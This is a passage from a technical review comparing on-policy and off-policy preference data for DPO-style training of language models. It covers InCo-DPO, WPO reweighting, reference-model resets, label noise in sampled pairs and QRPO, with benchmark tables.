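| Official solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 29.2% | 72.2% | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.2% | 74.8% | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Official solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.6% | 80.2% | 3.2% | 39.5% |

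The results for the 33B model do not fully support the paper's conclusion that any off-policy data hurts. On MATH, all four combinations improved the model, and their scores differ by less than 2 points, each with a standard error of about 1 point. When only final answers are graded, the fully off-policy pairs did best, at 38.1% against 37.5% for the on-policy pairs. On SuperCLUE-Math, mixing the two sources within a pair hurt performance, but fully off-policy pairs did as well as on-policy ones.

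The 13B results show larger differences, but none of that model's training data was on-policy. The researchers reused the 33B model's answers because the 13B model could not write enough good ones. They argue that the two models produce similar text, but the 13B model gives the chosen answers an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 under the 33B model. The 13B result is therefore better evidence for learning from a stronger, closely related model. (The paper's combined scores for the 13B model also weight each test set by the size of the other.)

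Judging by the log-probabilities, mixed pairs may have done badly because a policy can widen their margin by learning to recognise who wrote a response, whether or not it learns to solve problems. Assuming responses of 200 tokens, the 33B model's average margin grew by only about 0.02 on the on-policy pairs, but by 4.6 when official solutions were paired with the model's own answers and by 6.3 when the model's answers were paired with Qwen's. At those larger margins, the average pair has almost no weight left, while an on-policy pair still has a weight of about 0.5.

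### Evidence against a general rule

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *InCo-DPO* that off-policy pairs can work better than on-policy ones. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and sampled five responses to each, either from the policy or from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model. They then used a reward model, ArmoRM, to select the best and worst responses as a pair. When the policy was Mistral-Base, a 7B model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, Qwen's pairs gave a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the policy's own.

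With models that had already gone through more training, the on-policy pairs were ahead. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates here and below are adjusted for response length, and Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts:

| Policy | Pairs from | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before training | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| | The policy | 48.1% | 35.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% | 35.1% |
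| Gemma-2-9B-it | Before training | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| | The policy | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8% | 54.6% |

With Qwen's pairs, Llama got 95% of the AlpacaEval improvement it got with its own pairs, and Gemma got 87%. The choice of outside model mattered more than whether the pairs came from an outside model at all. Gemma reached 65.9% with pairs from Llama-3.3-70B but only 57.2% with pairs from Athene-70B, a model of similar size.

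Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models for two rounds, with either source in each round. The off-policy pairs were UltraFeedback's own responses, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled everything. AlpacaEval 2.0 gave these win rates:

| Data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
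| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

On-policy pairs were better for Llama in every round. Zephyr, which started here from a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, gained more from off-policy pairs at first. After training on those, it gained much more from on-policy pairs. Phi-2, a 2.7B model, did slightly better with off-policy pairs throughout, but its scores are so low and so close together that this is weak evidence.

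Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. The model needs diverse responses while it knows little about the preferences, and good responses later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were off-policy, and better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback.

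The change between rounds therefore can't depend only on whether the policy wrote the data. Diversity may not be the cause either, because two very different responses also tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label correctly. The experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from that of easier labelling.

### What could reconcile the results

Pan and colleagues found that chosen responses matter more than rejected ones, which explains much of the disagreement. On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response while always rejecting the worst one raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response varied.

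They also prove that DPO can come close to plain imitation. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. Over a policy's own samples, the average gradient of the log-probability is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

While all pairs have a weight near one half, the pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average, leaving only the push towards the chosen responses. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. If the policy mostly imitates the chosen responses, it matters a great deal who wrote them.

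An on-policy pair can't contain a good response unless the policy sometimes generates one. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. Before training, the larger of the two Baichuan models got full marks on 25.7% of the MATH test problems and the smaller on 6.0%. If all problems were equally hard, eight samples would include a fully correct answer 91% of the time for the larger model but only 39% for the smaller one.

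This fits the pattern across papers. Mistral-Base and Zephyr are similar models that wrote weak responses, and both gained more from outside data at first. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote better responses than most of those in UltraFeedback, and on-policy pairs beat that dataset by 6.3 points. On-policy pairs beat Qwen2.5-72B's much better responses by only 1.2 points. The two papers used different labellers, but we would expect the narrower gap if response quality matters.

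Qwen's responses scored higher than Llama's and Gemma's own but still gave slightly worse results, so quality isn't the only factor. Some of their benefit seems to be lost because the policy assigns them low probability. A response from another source therefore has to be enough better than the policy's own to make up for that loss.

Sun and colleagues propose a test that takes little compute for choosing between responses from the policy and responses from the dataset. For each prompt, a preference model compares two responses from each source, and the developer trains on the source that wins more often. (Their formula for the reported score swaps the two counts, but the algorithm is clear.) Across five models with three starting points each, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. However, nine of these cases involved weak models, for which the dataset was always the better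 source. Since the test measures only quality, it could also lead developers to wrongly choose responses from a strong outside model such as Qwen.

### Mixing the two sources

Developers can also combine the sources, for example by starting with off-policy pairs and then switching to on-policy ones. This order gave Zephyr a win rate of 33.3%, compared with 22.2% for the reverse. But when Sun and colleagues used SLiC's loss instead of DPO's, adding an on-policy round after an off-policy one lowered Llama's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

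Another option is to mix both kinds of data. Pan and colleagues found that adding 10% of on-policy data to pairs with good chosen responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and that 20% did no better. With poor chosen responses, adding 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. They kept the shares small partly because of warnings, which they attribute to the report on the Tulu 3 models among other works, that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

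In InCo-DPO, the stronger model writes the first few tokens of a response and the policy writes the rest. In one example, the prompt asks for a specific event, and the policy on its own declines to give one. When the response starts with "A few years ago", the policy describes an event in detail. Across UltraFeedback, the ArmoRM score of the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the final score, although responses shorter than 100 tokens inflate this figure.

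Openings of two to ten tokens worked best. Longer ones made the responses less like the policy's own without improving them much. Llama's win rate was 48.1% with ordinary on-policy pairs and 50.6% with this method, and Gemma's was 68.4% and 71.9%. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their own method but used recommended settings for the on-policy runs.

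### Reweighting by the policy's probability

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) keeps off-policy pairs but gives less weight to responses that the policy would be unlikely to write. The weight of a response is

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\sum_v \pi(v)^2}\right)$$

where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that position. It prevents the weight from penalising a response merely because many continuations are possible. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.54 and the tokens contribute factors of 1.30, 0.37 and 0.19. Wang and colleagues measured average weights of 0.91 for Gemma's own responses and 0.54 for Qwen's.

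For each prompt, they added one response from Qwen to four from the policy, and trained with WPO. Gemma's win rate was higher than with DPO on its own responses (72.3% compared with 68.4%), but Llama's was lower (36.1% compared with 48.1%). They suspect that Llama forgot earlier training but did not test this.

In a more direct test, Gemma rewrote Qwen's responses in its own words. These rewrites had an average weight of 0.68, so they were still fairly unlikely under the policy. DPO on them reached a win rate of 68.4%, and WPO reached 75.7%. For responses with short openings from Qwen, which had a weight of 0.90, WPO improved the win rate only from 71.9% to 73.1%. Reweighting helped most when the responses were unlikely under the policy, as intended. But it also gives little weight to excellent responses that the policy rarely writes, and such responses may be the reason for using outside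 data.

### Resetting the reference model

Developers who repeat the sampling must decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that keeping the original model can make reinforcement learning very slow. They use the term "coverage collapse" for cases where the best response becomes rarer during training even while the average reward rises.

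A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a policy gives the best response (reward 1) a probability of 5%, a decent one (reward 0.9) 75%, and a useless one (reward 0) 20%. A plain policy-gradient step changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. After a step of size one, the average reward rises from 0.725 to 0.760, but the probability of the best response falls from 5.0% to 4.7%, because the decent response is so common that its logit rises more.

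Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model writes the best response at least one time in six, yet the number of steps needed to get within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A KL penalty against the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal rewards is too weak to protect the best response. Regular resets allow a strong penalty, since the policy has to move only a short distance each time. For a simplified class of policies, the number of steps then grows only as about 1/ε³.

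If the policy reached the optimum in every round, $t$ rounds would give

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. Four rounds at β = 0.4 would therefore lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Resets make the route easier, but they also let the policy drift further from where it began.

The theory covers methods that use reward scores, including one that applies a squared loss to pairs of on-policy responses, but it does not cover DPO's logistic loss. For DPO, the earlier stopping formula indicates how resets affect label errors. Each reset returns all margins to zero, so fresh labels can push the policy just as far again. With 20% random flips and clear-cut preferences, three full rounds would give a total margin of 4.2 instead of 1.39. In the earlier example of annotators who favour padded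 answers, the same three rounds would widen the wrong margin on the affected pairs from −0.85 to −2.5, and a 60% preference would become 77%. Resets therefore recover some of the margin lost to random errors, but they also amplify biases and weak preferences.

Huang and colleagues list several openly documented recipes that reset the reference: those for DeepSeek's models, Kimi K1.5 and K2, and ProRL. ProRL's developers reported that the penalty against a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss. These recipes are for reinforcement learning on rewards, not for DPO. Huang and colleagues find little consensus on other choices, such as which objective to optimise, among the recipes for leading open models, including the Olmo team's.

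### Close pairs and wrong labels

On-policy sampling can make label noise worse. A developer who replaces pairs of strong and weak models' responses with pairs from a single model could easily narrow the reward gap within each pair from, say, 2 to 0.5. If the judge mislabels a pair with probability σ(−gap), its error rate would rise from 12% to 38%. By the rule for random flips, 100 pairs would then be worth only 6 clean ones instead of 58.

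Choosing the best and worst of several samples widens the gap. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| Samples per prompt | Wrong labels | Clean pairs that 100 pairs are worth | Clean pairs per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 9 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 22% | 32 | 6.5 |
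| 8 | 17% | 44 | 5.6 |

With a judge this noisy, drawing four or five samples per prompt makes the best use of a fixed sampling budget, whereas two would be enough with a very accurate judge. The advantage of drawing more samples also shrinks if later rounds make the policy's responses more alike. If the standard deviation of the true rewards drops to 0.25, best-against-worst selection from five samples mislabels about 34% of pairs. Raising the sampling temperature helps only a little. In the InCo-DPO experiments, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 widened the average reward gap by 9%, and the win rate peaked at 0.7.

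Best-against-worst selection doesn't protect against bias. If a judge favours long answers, and this bias varies between responses as much as true quality does, choosing each pair from five samples instead of two roughly doubles the average difference within the pair in both quality and bias. Training then pushes the policy more strongly towards longer answers as well as better ones.

Pairing the best sample with the worst may bring only a small benefit in practice. According to Pan and colleagues, Khaki and colleagues (2024) got similar results when they paired the best sample with a random one. In Pan and colleagues' own experiments, pairing the best response with the worst instead of the second-best raised AlpacaEval win rates by 1.3 points on one dataset and 2.9 on another. Those experiments used off-policy responses of varied quality, so wrong labels were probably less of a problem than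 they would be for samples from one model.

Matrenok and colleagues object to converting scores into pairs at all. If both responses are better than what the policy usually writes, DPO still pushes one of them down relative to the other. Their method, QRPO, gives every response its own target. It first computes the response's quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The policy then learns to satisfy

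$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = q - \beta \log\!\big[\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big]$$

With β at 0.1, the last term is 0.77, so responses above the 77th percentile become more likely and the rest become less likely. If the judge ranks two responses at the 95th and 85th percentiles in the wrong order, their targets are swapped, but both responses still become more likely. In DPO, the same mistake would reverse the label. However, the developer must generate and score extra reference responses to estimate the quantiles.

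On LeetCode programming problems, an 8B Llama model passed an average of 32.7% of test cases after QRPO and 30.2% after DPO, up from 20.9%. The uncertainties are 1.0 and 1.4 points, so this is only weak evidence that QRPO is better. Matrenok and colleagues also report that training directly on a robust reward model's scores leads to less length bias than first turning the scores into preferences.
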